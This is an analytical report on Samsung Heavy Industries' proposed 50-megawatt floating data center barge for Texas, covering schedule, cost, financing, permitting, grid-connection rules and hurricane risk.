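Keppel has started construction, so it is further along than SHI. Its project will be a good test of whether a tall, purpose-built floating data center works in a busy port. But Keppel had an unusually strong reason to build on water because Singapore has very little spare land. Success there would not prove that a barge makes commercial sense in Texas.

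The Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean and the Singaporean company Seatrium have reached roughly the stage SHI reached in April. 김 reports that Hanwha Ocean has secured certification for the basic design of its 60-megawatt center. Bureau Veritas (2026), a classification society, approved Seatrium's concept on July 27. Seatrium would put six independent 5-megawatt modules on a barge without engines and is working on a 100-megawatt version. HD Hyundai, the third large Korean shipbuilding group, is concentrating on floating power supplies for data centers.

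Seatrium's modular design is attractive because each module has its own cooling and power distribution, so one fault should disable at most a sixth of the computing. The builder could also test a complete module on land first. The drawback is that the modules duplicate equipment. SHI could use the same approach with ten 5-megawatt modules, but it has not published its barge's internal layout.

Most of these projects would stay close to shore. In October 2026 the Japanese shipping company NYK and three partners proposed floating data centers alongside existing quays, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026). They see the port version as a step toward offshore centers, where access, data links and independent power are still significant problems. SHI also plans to develop its nearshore model before its offshore one.

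The exceptions are small or experimental. *The Ocean May Be the Next Home for AI Data Centers* (Curry, 2026) reports that the American company Aikido planned to put a 100-kilowatt demonstration beneath a floating wind turbine off Norway in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* describes Ocean 3, a device that generates its own electricity from waves. Neither would show much about a 50-megawatt barge on a river.

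Demand for all these designs remains uncertain. 유 cites a BIS Research forecast that the world market for floating data centers will reach $733 million in 2033, about a thousandth of the forecast for all data centers. At Stockton's asking price per megawatt, two of SHI's barges would cost nearly that much. Forecasts for such a young market are little better than guesses, and one large order would make this one wrong. Lee Shin-hyung, a professor of naval architecture at Seoul National University, told 유 that a company entering the business without a long-term contract from a big technology company may find the market smaller than it hoped.

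### How much of SHI's design has already worked

Slashdot's headline calls SHI's project the "World's First Large Floating Data Center". That description is fair for now, because no floating data center of tens of megawatts appears to be operating anywhere. The floating center in Stockton is small, and HiCloud's larger center is underwater. But SHI may not be first, because Keppel is already building its floating data center and MOL hopes to open one a year before SHI.

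The table compares the main parts of SHI's design with the closest example in operation.

| Part of the design | Closest example | Difference from SHI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| River-water cooling on a barge | Stockton, 6.5 MW since 2021 | SHI's barge has nearly 8 times the capacity |
| Electricity from shore | Stockton, with a feed of about 10 MW | SHI needs about 55 MW |
| AI servers cooled by outside water | HiCloud, up to 24 MW | HiCloud's servers are in sealed underwater modules |
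| Cabinets of 120 kW on a floating hull | Stockton, 55 kW as standard | No known example at 120 kW |
| Main power from fuel cells on a hull | A 150 kW unit on a cruise ship | SHI would need more than 360 times as much |
| Mooring in open water | No commercial example | Planned only for SHI's later model |

The first Texas barge depends mainly on the items in the first four rows, and none of them looks like a fundamental obstacle. Once clean water reaches a 120-kilowatt cabinet, cooling it on a calm river is much the same as cooling it in a building. SHI could also scale up cooling and power distribution by repeating smaller units, for example by filling its barge with 20 halls the size of Stockton's largest, each with its own pumps and heat exchangers.

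All 20 halls on SHI's barge would share a hull, a mooring and probably a river intake, so a blocked screen or a serious fire could stop 50 megawatts instead of 6.5. AI training also makes power demand swing by 30 to 60 percent within milliseconds, according to Genco, which would be 15 to 30 megawatts on the barge. Nobody has yet shown that batteries can absorb such swings on a floating data center of this size.

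## Whether a shipyard can build it faster and as cheaply

SHI could plausibly build a 50-megawatt barge in about 12 months if it started with finished drawings and had already ordered the main electrical equipment. It would probably need a construction contract by about February 2027 to open the barge in Texas by mid-2028. SHI also claims that the barge would cost about as much as a building on land. That is plausible, but nobody can check it until SHI quotes a price.

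### What SHI claims

Both claims come from Kim Kyung-hee's November interview with Bloomberg. In the extracts Slashdot reproduces, Kim said SHI could deliver a barge from its Korean yard about a year sooner than a developer could finish a comparable project on land in the United States. "We can supply it in as little as about 12 months," he said. He acknowledged that floating data centers generally cost more to build, but said cheaper Korean labor and a shorter construction period could bring the total "roughly in line" with a US building.

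These figures come from the seller, and Voltgrid News points out that nobody has independently checked them. Kim's phrase "as little as" makes 12 months the best case, and "could" allows for a higher price.

Karpowership, the Turkish operator of floating power plants, also expects floating data centers to be faster to build than onshore ones, according to Bloomberg's *Power-Barge Firm Plans Floating Data Centers to Meet AI Demand* (2025). The argument therefore has some appeal to companies that know shipyards, but neither Samsung nor Karpowership has delivered a floating data center yet.

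### Why a shipyard can save time

On land, a developer usually has to prepare the site, then put up the building, then install most of the equipment. A shipyard can build the barge while another crew prepares the riverbank. Mousterian's Min Suh said in August that fabrication advances "in parallel with sitework rather than after it", according to Pipeline.

The yard can also overlap its own work. Shipbuilders assemble a hull from large steel blocks, and they can fit pipes, cables and machinery into one block while welders are still working on another. In April, Samsung Heavy Industries (SHI) attributed its shorter lead times to doing design, manufacturing and equipment integration at the same time.

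The time each method takes is roughly:

land = site work + construction + testing

barge = the longer of site work and (yard work + voyage) + connection and testing

If a data center on land needs 6 months of site work, 15 of construction and 3 of testing, it opens after 24 months. If a floating one needs 12 months in the shipyard, 2 for the voyage and 2 for connection and testing, it opens after 16 months, which is 8 months sooner. It would open a full year sooner only if Kim's 12 months also covered the voyage, connection and testing.

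The time saving nearly disappears if the site has to wait for electricity. If the grid connection takes 30 months, the barge would open after 32 months and the building after 33. Building in a shipyard therefore saves the most time at a site that already has power.

Developers on land can also build quickly. They buy power and cooling equipment in factory-made modules, which gives them some of the shipyard's advantage. The developer Crusoe started building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and Oracle delivered the first cabinets of Nvidia chips about a year later. xAI got its first Memphis data center running in 122 days because it used an empty factory. Kim's comparison is fair for an ordinary American project, but a barge would not be a year faster than the fastest projects on land.

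### The latest date for a construction contract

According to 류 (2026), in *삼성중공업, ‘바다 위 데이터센터’ 2028년 띄운다…AI 신시장 정조준*, the first barge is meant to be ready for service by the second quarter of 2028, which means by June 30 at the latest. How early the buyer must sign the EPC contract depends on what Kim's 12 months include, which he did not specify in the published extracts.

The voyage from SHI's Geoje yard to Texas is about 10,000 nautical miles through the Panama Canal. A heavy-lift ship, which carries a barge on its deck, would take about 33 days at 12.5 knots, so two months is a reasonable estimate for the trip, including loading and unloading. Mooring the barge, connecting it and testing its power and cooling might take another two months. The tenant could then need three months to install 400 cabinets and get them working. The table shows the running total after each step.

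| Work that the 12 months leave out | Total time | Latest date for the EPC contract |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | End of June 2027 |
| Voyage | 14 months | End of April 2027 |
| Voyage, mooring, connection and testing | 16 months | End of February 2027 |
| The same, plus server installation | 19 months | End of November 2026 |
| The same, plus six months of detailed design | 25 months | End of May 2026 |

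The last two dates have already passed, but the target could still be met, because "ready for service" probably means ready for the tenant's servers, and SHI and Mousterian can finish much of the detailed design before anyone orders a barge. The end of February 2027 is therefore the most realistic deadline for signing. If the buyer signed at the end of 2027 instead, the data center would open the same 16 months later, at the end of April 2029.

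Electrical equipment could force an earlier decision. Manufacturers of transformers and switchgear, the cabinets of heavy switches that distribute power, have had long order books since the AI boom began, and buyers commonly wait a year or more. If a transformer takes 18 months to arrive and the yard has to install it by month 8 of construction, someone has to order it 10 months before construction starts. For a contract signed in February 2027, that would have been April 2026. SHI could avoid the problem by reserving places in a factory's queue or by using equipment it had bought for another project, but it has not announced either.

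### SHI's record with floating gas plants

SHI has built large and complicated vessels for years. By early 2025 it had won orders for five of the nine floating LNG plants ordered worldwide, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Heavy Industries to Deploy Floating LNG Production Facility*. These plants have taken far longer than 12 months to build.

| Plant | Customer | Order | Departure from the yard | Time |
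|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude | Shell | 2011 | June 2017 | About 6 years |
| PFLNG Dua | Petronas | Early 2014 | February 2020 | 6 years |
| Coral Sul | Eni | Mid-2017 | November 2021 | About 4.5 years |
| PFLNG Tiga | Petronas | December 2022 | Planned for February 2027 | About 4 years |

Some of the delay came from outside SHI's yard. Petronas, Malaysia's state oil company, had wanted PFLNG Dua in 2018 but postponed it after oil prices fell. Prelude took two years after leaving Geoje to ship its first cargo because starting up the plant at sea was difficult. Coral Sul, by contrast, shipped its first cargo in November 2022, the year Eni had planned to begin production, even though much of the construction took place during the pandemic.

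A floating gas plant is a poor guide to how long a barge takes to build. According to Asia Economy, the hull of one such plant, PFLNG Tiga, is 281 meters long and 64 meters wide. It weighed about 50,000 tonnes at launch and was to carry another 40,000 tonnes of processing equipment. A barge 100 meters long and 40 meters wide, sitting 4 meters deep in the water, would weigh 16,000 tonnes fully loaded, less than a fifth of that 90,000-tonne total. It would also have no equipment for processing gas at minus 162°C.

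Ordinary ships are a better comparison. A large yard often takes a year to a year and a half to build a gas carrier, which is more complicated than a barge, counting from the first steel cut to delivery. But the customer may wait about three years after ordering, because other ships are ahead in the queue. Kim's 12 months are credible if he was counting from the first steel cut. If he was counting from when the contract is signed, SHI would also need a dock and workers to be available immediately.

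SHI's yard is busy. By September 2026, the company had won $10.5 billion of orders, or 76 percent of its target for the year, according to *‘바다 위 LNG 생산공장’ 굳히는 삼성重···설계역량 선제 확충* (이, 2026). The orders included two floating LNG plants, and SHI was hiring designers so that it could run several such projects at once. One small barge should still fit in, especially if SHI had another yard build the hull and kept the electrical work.

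Mousterian's promise of 1.5 gigawatts in three years would be much harder for the yard to meet. If the first of 30 barges arrived after 12 months and the rest followed at even intervals, SHI would have about 15 under construction at any time. TechRadar reported that some analysts doubted the pace, which also depends on permits and tenants.

### What became of the nuclear barge

SHI's earlier plan to commercialize a floating nuclear power station, also by 2028, helps in judging the data center's date. World Nuclear News reported that the barge would use the Danish company Seaborg's molten salt reactor, in which liquid salt carries the fuel and acts as the coolant.

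The 2028 date was always conditional. SHI planned to commercialize the barge after Seaborg demonstrated the reactor and engineers completed the detailed design of the whole plant, according to Jeong's *Samsung Heavy Industries Accelerates Development of 'Nuclear Power Plants at Sea'*. SHI had an approval in principle for the hull, but it could not control when the reactor would be ready.

SHI has since broadened the idea and is developing a platform for several reactor types with Sargent & Lundy. It has not announced an order for the molten salt barge. A nuclear plant with no order and no licensed reactor in 2026 has almost no chance of operating commercially by 2028, so SHI will very probably miss that target.

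The data center's 2028 date is much more achievable because it needs no new kind of reactor and the Stockton barge has already shown that the basic arrangement works. But the date also depends on a tenant, a site and a power connection, which are outside SHI's control. SHI has once before published a target year that assumed its partners would deliver on time.

### What 50 megawatts cost on land

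A new data center in the United States cost very roughly $10 million to $14 million per megawatt of IT capacity in 2025 and 2026. That covers the building and its power and cooling equipment but not the computers. At $12 million per megawatt, a 50-megawatt building would cost $600 million, so SHI's barge would have to cost about that much for Kim's claim to hold.

The chips cost more than the building. At an assumed $3.5 million for each Blackwell cabinet, 400 cabinets would cost $1.4 billion, or $28 million per megawatt. The tenant normally buys the chips, and they would cost the same on a barge. If the barge cost 10 percent more than a building, the extra $60 million would raise the combined cost of facility and chips by only 3 percent.

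Few prices are available for data centers on or under water. Fortune reports that HiCloud's underwater center off Shanghai cost $226 million, or $9.4 million per megawatt at its stated 24 megawatts. That is slightly below the American range, but Chinese construction is cheaper and the price may include some servers. Nautilus asked $6.9 million per megawatt for the Stockton complex, but an asking price for a used facility on a 1969 hull is little help in pricing a new barge.

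### Whether Korean labor can pay for the hull

In Kim's argument, Korean labor and faster construction save money, while the hull and its protection against the water add to the cost. The table illustrates this with assumed figures, starting from the $600 million building. Of that price, $330 million is assumed to be for power and cooling equipment and $150 million for labor.

| Difference from a building on land | Effect on cost |
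|---|---|
| Korean labor at half the American cost | −$75 million |
| No land or building shell | −$70 million |
| One year less of interest during construction | −$21 million |
| Hull of 10,000 tonnes at $4,000 a tonne | +$40 million |
| Marine protection adding 10% to equipment costs | +$33 million |
| Mooring, work on the bank and voyage | +$30 million |
| **Total** | **−$63 million** |

On these figures the barge would cost about $537 million, a tenth less than the building. But if Korean labor saved 30 percent instead of half, and marine protection added 25 percent to equipment costs, the barge would cost about $17 million more. Kim's description of the cost as "roughly in line" falls between these two results. Steel is a small part of the cost in both cases, so most of the uncertainty is in labor and equipment.

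The estimate leaves out the margin that a prudent yard would add to its price for risk. SHI would have no earlier barge to learn from when building the first one, and under a fixed-price contract it would pay for its own mistakes. Losses on offshore projects were the main reason for SHI's operating loss of about 1.5 trillion won in 2015.

SHI also wants to earn more from data centers than from ordinary ships. 류 reports that analysts at DS Investment & Securities, a Korean brokerage, see floating data centers as higher-priced and more profitable than merchant vessels. Any extra profit for SHI would reduce the savings that Kim describes. Import duties could reduce those savings further. If the United States charged a 10 percent duty on a $540 million barge, the buyer would pay $54 million, nearly all of the saving in the table.

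Later barges should be cheaper because SHI could reuse the drawings and its workers would know what had gone wrong with the first one. Converge Digest also says repeatable shipyard production could make costs more predictable if the builder reaches sufficient scale. A single pair of barges in Texas would bring only a little of that benefit.

### What a year is worth

Large tenants in the United States were paying very roughly $130 to $200 a month for each kilowatt in 2025 and 2026, usually with electricity on top. At $150:

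50,000 kilowatts × $150 × 12 months = $90 million a year

Opening a year early would bring the owner $70 million that year, which is $90 million in rent minus an assumed $20 million in running costs. But if the tenant signs a 15-year lease, the owner collects the same 15 years of rent, starting a year sooner.

If investors discount later payments at 8 percent a year, receiving the 15 years of income one year earlier is worth about $41 million today. But because the yard builds the barge in one year instead of two, the owner has to pay for it about six months sooner on average, which offsets about $22 million of that gain. The net gain is around $20 million, or 3 percent of the price.

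Kim's cost comparison already includes part of that gain. The shorter construction period saves interest, which helps bring the barge's cost level with the building's. A buyer who also counted that saving as a benefit of opening early would be counting it twice.

The tenant has more to gain than the owner. If it rented out 30,000 chips for 80 percent of the year at an assumed $3 an hour each, it would take in about $630 million. It would have $230 million left after subtracting $280 million for a fifth of the chips' cost, $90 million in rent and about $30 million for electricity. At $2 an hour, it would have only about $20 million left. A tenant that is short of powered space could reasonably pay a higher rent for a barge that opens early, but how much more depends mostly on the price of computing.

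Delay is expensive for the same reason. If the chips last five years, a tenant that has already bought them loses about $23 million in value for every month they sit in a warehouse. The tenant would want SHI to promise a firm date and pay for lateness. Giella quotes SHI's chief executive, Sung-an Choi, offering "schedule certainty" as one of the shipbuilder's strengths. The EPC contract would show how much SHI is prepared to pay if it delivers late.

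### The charter model

Mousterian may not have to buy the barge. Under a business model that Tom's Hardware describes, citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, shipowners would buy floating data centers and lease them to operators on long contracts, much as they charter tankers. In Texas, the money could flow like this:

1. A shipowner such as Capital orders the barge from SHI and pays for it, probably with a large bank loan.
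2. The shipowner charters the barge to Mousterian for a fixed annual sum.
3. Mousterian moors and runs it, and rents the computing space to a hyperscaler.
4. The hyperscaler's rent pays Mousterian's running costs and the charter, and the shipowner repays the bank from the charter.

The charter arrangement would suit SHI, which already knows how to sell to shipowners, and would let a start-up operate an asset it could not afford to buy. As of July 2026, however, SHI and its partners had not settled on a commercial model, according to 류.

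Mousterian's profit would be small. If a shipowner pays $600 million, wants a return of 8 percent and expects to sell the barge for 20 percent of its price after 15 years, it would need a charter fee of about $66 million a year. Mousterian would collect $90 million in rent and have $4 million left after paying the charter fee and $20 million in running costs. If the barge cost 10 percent more, the fee would rise to about $72 million and Mousterian would lose $2 million a year. The cost claim therefore matters a great deal to Mousterian, even though a tenant with $1.4 billion of chips might hardly notice the difference. A rent of $180 per kilowatt would bring in another $18 million a year, more than enough to cover the increase.

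A tanker owner whose customer goes bankrupt can often find another within weeks, because thousands of cargoes need ships. The owner of a floating data center would have to find another operator that has both a tenant and a mooring with power. The owner would therefore want the hyperscaler's lease to last at least as long as the bank loan. It might also want a guarantee from the hyperscaler, since Mousterian is too new to offer much security.

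### Moving, maintaining and insuring the barge

Moving a floating data center would cost so much that owners would do it only if they were in trouble, although Capital's Jerry Kalogiratos, quoted in Tom's Hardware, calls mobility a "unique advantage." The owner would lose about $22 million in rent during a three-month interruption, and a tow, a new mooring and new cables could easily bring the total to $50 million. The next river might also be shallower or warmer, or a low bridge might block the route. Resale value is also uncertain, because there are very few buyers for a used floating data center. An assumed resale price of 20 percent after 15 years could be too high, particularly if future chips need denser cabinets and more cooling than the barge can provide.

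A barge needs maintenance that a building doesn't. Divers have to inspect the hull and mooring, and crews have to renew coatings and the metal blocks that corrode in place of the steel. Merchant ships also go into drydock regularly so that surveyors can examine the bottom. If the barge had to leave for two months, the owner would lose $15 million in rent and the tenant's idle chips would lose about $47 million in value. Classification societies can accept underwater inspections instead for vessels that stay moored, and SHI should design the barge to qualify. A hull can last a long time with proper care, as the one in Stockton shows.

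Insurance should be affordable but complicated. At an assumed annual premium of half a percent, insuring a $600 million barge would cost $3 million a year. With the tenant's chips aboard, a single fire or sinking could destroy $2 billion of property. Marine insurers already cover cruise ships worth about that much by sharing the risk among many companies, but they have decades of accident records for cruise ships and almost none for floating data centers.

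Lenders have the same difficulty. Converge Digest expects that they may need new ways to assess a facility that is part vessel and part data center. If caution raised the return the shipowner needed from 8 percent to 9, the annual charter fee would rise by nearly $5 million, more than the $4 million that Mousterian had left.

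## Permits, grid access and local effects at a Texas site

Putting a data center on water does not speed up permitting in Texas. A barge needs several federal approvals that a building on land often does not, and Houston has no zoning to delay the building. The barge's advantage is that a single unit, at about 55 megawatts, falls below the threshold for the pause Texas placed on large data centers in August 2026. Two units at one site would probably exceed it.

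### The river and the plant

Kim told Bloomberg, in extracts reproduced on Slashdot, that SHI is looking at inland waterways rather than exposed coastal sites to reduce the risk from hurricanes. According to press reports, the first barge would sit beside a combined-cycle gas plant in Houston. The companies have not named the river or the plant.

The barge's size limits the choice of site. The Gulf Intracoastal Waterway, the main barge route along the Texas coast, is about 3.7 meters deep and 38 meters wide for much of its length. SHI has not published the hull's dimensions, but a barge 40 meters wide with a 4-meter draft would not fit. SHI would have to build a narrower, shallower hull or choose a site on a channel dredged for ocean-going ships.

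The Houston Ship Channel is deep enough for the floating data center, and several gas-fired plants stand near it. The channel runs about 80 kilometers from the Gulf of Mexico to the city, so a mooring at its upper end would be inland. But the channel is tidal and storm surge can travel up it, so a Houston site would reduce the hurricane risk less than its distance from the Gulf suggests.

### Permissions for a moored barge

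The Army Corps of Engineers regulates structures in navigable water, including mooring piles, docks, underwater cables and water intakes, under Section 10 of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899. For a project this unusual, the Corps would probably require an individual permit. Before deciding on one, the Corps publishes the application, takes comments, consults wildlife agencies and weighs the effects on shipping and the environment. General permits are quicker, but the one for commercial buildings covers small amounts of fill in non-tidal water and would not authorize a mooring.

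| Permission | Who decides | Official time |
|---|---|---|
| Structures and dredging in navigable water | Army Corps of Engineers | 264 days on average for an individual permit in fiscal 2018 |
| Work that could affect a federal ship channel | Army Corps of Engineers | 90 days after a complete request |
| Certification that the work meets state water standards | Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) | Up to one year |
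| Discharge of heated water | TCEQ | Application due at least 180 days before discharge |
| Air permit for generators | TCEQ | Depends on emissions |
| Transfers of LNG at the waterfront | Coast Guard | Letter of intent at least a year before construction |

Mousterian can apply for most of these permits at the same time. If it applied in January 2027 and the Corps took its average time, the Corps permit would arrive around October 2027, months before a barge ordered in February could reach Texas. A formal endangered species review can take 135 days, and a contested hearing on a state permit can add about half a year. The permits could therefore arrive in time for a mid-2028 opening, but only if Mousterian applies soon, and the Corps needs an exact location to evaluate a mooring.

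Mousterian would also need a water right from TCEQ to divert river water, even if it returned nearly all the water, and a lease or license from whoever owns the riverbed. A land-based data center that buys city water needs neither.

A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Two barges would qualify but one would not, which is the opposite of how the Texas pause treats them.

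### Whether the barge is a vessel

American law defines a vessel as any craft "used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on water". The Supreme Court narrowed that definition in *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), when it held that a floating home was not a vessel because a reasonable observer would not think its builder had designed it to any practical degree to carry people or things over water. The home had no engine or rudder, and it carried little besides its own furnishings when tugs moved it. In 2005, the Court had found that a dredge was a vessel, although it rarely traveled far, because it carried workers and machinery from place to place.

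SHI's barge is closer to the floating home. It would not propel itself, it might stay at one mooring for 15 years, and its servers are more like furnishings than cargo. The federal appeals court that covers Texas has held that an indefinitely moored casino boat was not a vessel. But SHI's partner Capital promotes the mobility of floating data centers, and a lawyer for an injured worker could use that to argue that the barge is a vessel. The Coast Guard can give its own view on whether a particular craft is a vessel, and Mousterian would be wise to ask for it before the design is final.

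Whether the barge is legally a vessel affects its financing. Banks finance tankers by registering a mortgage on the ship, and that mortgage ranks ahead of many other claims. The charter model, in which a shipowner buys the barge with a bank loan, is therefore simpler if the barge is a vessel. If it is legally closer to a building, the lender needs a different kind of security, and city building and fire codes could apply to a hull that SHI designed to ABS's rules.

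The Jones Act should not stop a Korean-built barge from operating in Texas. The 1920 law requires goods shipped between American ports to travel on American-built ships with American owners and crews. A moored data center would not carry goods between ports, and a foreign heavy-lift ship could deliver it because the voyage would start in Korea.

Moving the barge later would be harder. A foreign heavy-lift ship could not carry it from Texas to Louisiana, because the barge would then count as goods traveling between two American points. American tugs could tow it instead, although a tenant's servers on board might count as goods carried by the barge. The law also applies to fuel. Any barge that brought LNG from another American port would normally have to be American-built, and few such barges exist.

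### Rules for river water

The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on cooling water intakes, issued under the Clean Water Act, may be the hardest for SHI's design to meet. It protects fish from being pinned against intake screens, and eggs and larvae from being drawn through them. The rule applies to new facilities that take in more than 2 million gallons a day and use at least a quarter of it for cooling. The standards become much stricter at 10 million gallons a day.

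If it warmed its cooling water by 10°C, one 50-megawatt barge would take in about 27 million gallons a day. A new facility of that size normally has to cut its intake to what a recirculating system, such as one with a cooling tower, would need. Otherwise, it must show that other measures protect aquatic life about as well, which generally requires field studies of the fish and larvae at the site. If each cubic meter of river water held one larva, the barge would draw in about 103,000 larvae a day, and a low intake velocity doesn't protect larvae that cannot swim.

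The Stockton barge takes in 6.5 million gallons a day, so it falls below the stricter threshold. SHI's barge could not fall below it by using less water, because at 10 million gallons a day the water would have to warm by 27°C. River water taken in at 32°C would be discharged at 59°C.

SHI and Mousterian could avoid building a new water intake in at least two ways. They could put coolers on the outside of the hull, though these would be large and hard to keep clean. Or the barge could share the power plant's existing intake, if it has spare capacity. The strict standards cover new and enlarged intakes, so sharing might avoid them, which would be a good practical reason to moor beside an old plant. Sharing would not help much at a plant with cooling towers, because its intake would usually be small.

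The same standards limit a new intake on a freshwater river to 5 percent of the river's average annual flow. One barge would need a river that averages at least 24 cubic meters a second, and two would need 48. Buffalo Bayou, which runs through central Houston, carries only a few cubic meters a second in dry weather.

Texas also limits how much a discharge may warm the water outside a mixing zone around the outlet. The general limit is 5°F (2.8°C) in freshwater streams. In tidal rivers, it is 4°F for most of the year and 1.5°F (0.8°C) from June through August. Meeting the summer tidal limit would require mixing one barge's heat into at least 14 cubic meters of unheated water a second, compared with about 4 in a freshwater stream. Heat can also build up in tidal rivers because tides carry the same water back and forth past the barge.

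Regulators can allow more warming if the applicant shows that fish and shellfish will still thrive. Mousterian has responded publicly to concerns about the river by promising that the barge will return no process discharge, a promise repeated in W.Media's *SHI and M3 sign agreement to build 50 MW floating data center*. Heat is a pollutant under the Clean Water Act whether or not a process produces it, so the promise does not remove the need for a permit.

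If the berth needed to be deeper, dredging could disturb dioxins that decades of industry have left in parts of the ship channel and the lower San Jacinto River. The Corps would want the mud tested and disposed of safely.

### Air permits for onboard power

The Houston area has long had too much ozone. It is classified as a "severe" ozone area, so any source there that can emit 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source. Major sources need the strictest controls and must offset their emissions with reductions elsewhere.

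Gas engines supplying 55 megawatts all year would generate about 480 gigawatt-hours. With good catalysts, they might emit 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, or about 37 tons a year, which is still above the permit threshold. Without catalysts, they could emit 270 tons. Fuel cells emit almost no nitrogen oxides because they have no flame. In Houston, that is a stronger argument for fuel cells than their carbon dioxide emissions, which are similar to those of a good gas plant.

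A barge with shore power would be much easier to permit. Modern diesel generators with catalysts would emit about 4 tons a year if they ran at full load for 100 hours. Regulators may assume the generators will run for more hours than the owner expects, so Mousterian would probably have to accept a limit on running time.

### The pause on large grid connections

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. In his letter to ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission, Abbott (2026) put requests to connect at about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centers accounted for roughly 90 percent of that total.

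Much of that demand may never materialize. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that 1,800 projects are in the queue and that regulators and the industry suspect many are speculative. The average request is about 260 megawatts, nearly five times what one barge would need.

The Office of the Texas Governor's press release *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) said the audit had to finish before "any data center project moves forward". ERCOT applied the order more narrowly. It stopped approving the start of service for data centers and cryptocurrency facilities of 75 megawatts or more, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), but still let "medium loads", from 25 up to 75 megawatts, connect through their local utilities.

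One barge would be a medium load. The Next Web wrote that the state had frozen the grid SHI's project needs, and TechRadar thought it unclear whether regulators would treat floating facilities differently. ERCOT's threshold depends on megawatts, whether a facility is on land or water. Its rules add up the demand at a single site, so two barges together drawing 110 megawatts would be a large load.

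| | One barge, 55 MW | Two barges, 110 MW |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT category | Medium load | Large load |
| August 2026 pause | Does not apply | Applies |
| ERCOT's survey of community effects | Applies | Applies if the project is in the current study |
| Financial commitment at $50,000 per megawatt | Not required by this study | $5.5 million |
| State approval of supply from an existing plant | Generally not required | Required |

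A small project is not guaranteed a connection, because the local utility still needs a line and a substation with spare capacity. The barge would also be one of many projects of similar size. In April, ERCOT counted 157 medium data center and cryptocurrency projects totaling 8,766 megawatts, an average of 56 megawatts each.

A two-barge project would face more than a short delay. ERCOT is studying the first large projects together in a group called Batch Zero, and developers had to submit their eligibility documents in July 2026. SHI and Mousterian signed their engineering contract on July 22, two days before the final deadline. They have not announced that the Texas project is in the group. If it isn't, a second barge would have to wait for a later study. Batch Zero's results are due in April 2027, or later if the audit delays them.

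Projects that want ERCOT to treat their demand as firm must meet stricter tests. Depending on the category, the developer may have to attest that it has a confirmed customer, equipment orders and binding construction contracts. Mousterian had no tenant and no construction contract in early December, so it could not have met those tests.

### What the state wants to know

Abbott's letter requires each data center project to provide information on public subsidies, power, water, effects on neighbors, and ownership. ERCOT is collecting it from both medium and large projects. Weber (2026), in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway*, reported on September 18 that ERCOT had published the survey questions.

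Mousterian has a good answer on drinking water, because the barge would use none. Abbott's question about whether a facility will use "air-cooled, closed-loop, or another water-efficient cooling system" is more awkward, because the barge's inner loops are closed but the river water passes through once and leaves. Questions about ownership may also be difficult to answer while the partners are still deciding whether Mousterian, a shipowner or an investor will buy the barge.

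Abbott wrote that the state must deny any project that fails to comply with the audit. According to Inside Climate News, only 28 companies answered an earlier state survey of water use, which angered some lawmakers.

### Where the pauses stood in early December

On September 21, Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). He told TCEQ to pause the permits data centers were seeking until ERCOT finished its audit (Lopez, 2026, *Abbott directs TCEQ to pause data center permits*). This order was potentially more serious for a single barge, because the barge needs TCEQ's permission to discharge warm water no matter how little electricity it uses.

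Some permitting continued during the freeze, which ended early. Baddour's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and the mapping group FracTracker found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. TCEQ replied that it was complying with the directive, according to Foxhall's *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (2026). Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the agency had resumed reviewing data center permits by November 18.

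The grid audit was not finished on December 5. ERCOT planned to file its two reports on December 10, a week before the Public Utility Commission was due to meet. A four-month delay does little harm to a barge that needs power in 2028, but new conditions on large projects could matter more, especially if Mousterian's tenant insists on both units.

### Whether a neighboring plant would avoid the pause

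Buying power directly from the plant next door would not by itself exempt the barge. TechSpot reported that projects bringing their own power are exempt because they don't need the grid, which describes a data center with its own generators and no grid connection. The Houston gas plant presumably sells to the grid already, so the barge would not be adding new power.

Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, an existing power plant that wants to supply a large load behind its own meter generally needs approval from the Public Utility Commission. The commission has 180 days to decide and can impose conditions, such as requiring the data center to cut its demand in an emergency. The law's threshold is 75 megawatts, so a single barge would be too small to need approval, but a pair would need it even with a private cable.

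New generators beside the barge would still have to go through ERCOT's process for connecting power plants. In *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero*, energy lawyers Lahoti and Suazo (2026) write that behind-the-meter generation is "not an ERCOT bypass". They describe an arrangement in which a site promises never to draw more than a set amount from the grid. If two barges had a limit of 30 megawatts and their generators failed, they would have to shed 80 megawatts of load at once or start their backup engines.

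None of these rules favors water over land. A 55-megawatt building next to the same plant would get the same treatment.

### Hurricanes and floods

According to the National Hurricane Center's long-run estimates, a hurricane passes within about 90 kilometers of Galveston roughly once every nine years, and a major hurricane does so about once every 25 years. At those rates, the chance of at least one hurricane during a 15-year lease is about 83 percent, and the chance of at least one major hurricane is nearly 50 percent.

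Hurricane Ike raised the water in the upper ship channel by about 4 meters in 2008. A barge would float in such a flood, while a building on the same bank might have water in its server halls. But the mooring has to let the barge rise. If the barge slides up and down on steel piles, the piles must be taller than the worst surge plus waves, or it could float off the top. The cables need enough slack for the same movement, and the substation on the bank needs to be on high ground, because the barge loses its main power supply if the substation floods.

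Wind puts a heavy load on the mooring. A 50-meter-per-second wind hitting the side of a barge 100 meters long and standing 15 meters above the water would push on it with a force equal to the weight of about 230 tonnes. Offshore engineers deal with larger forces, and SHI has decades of experience with them.

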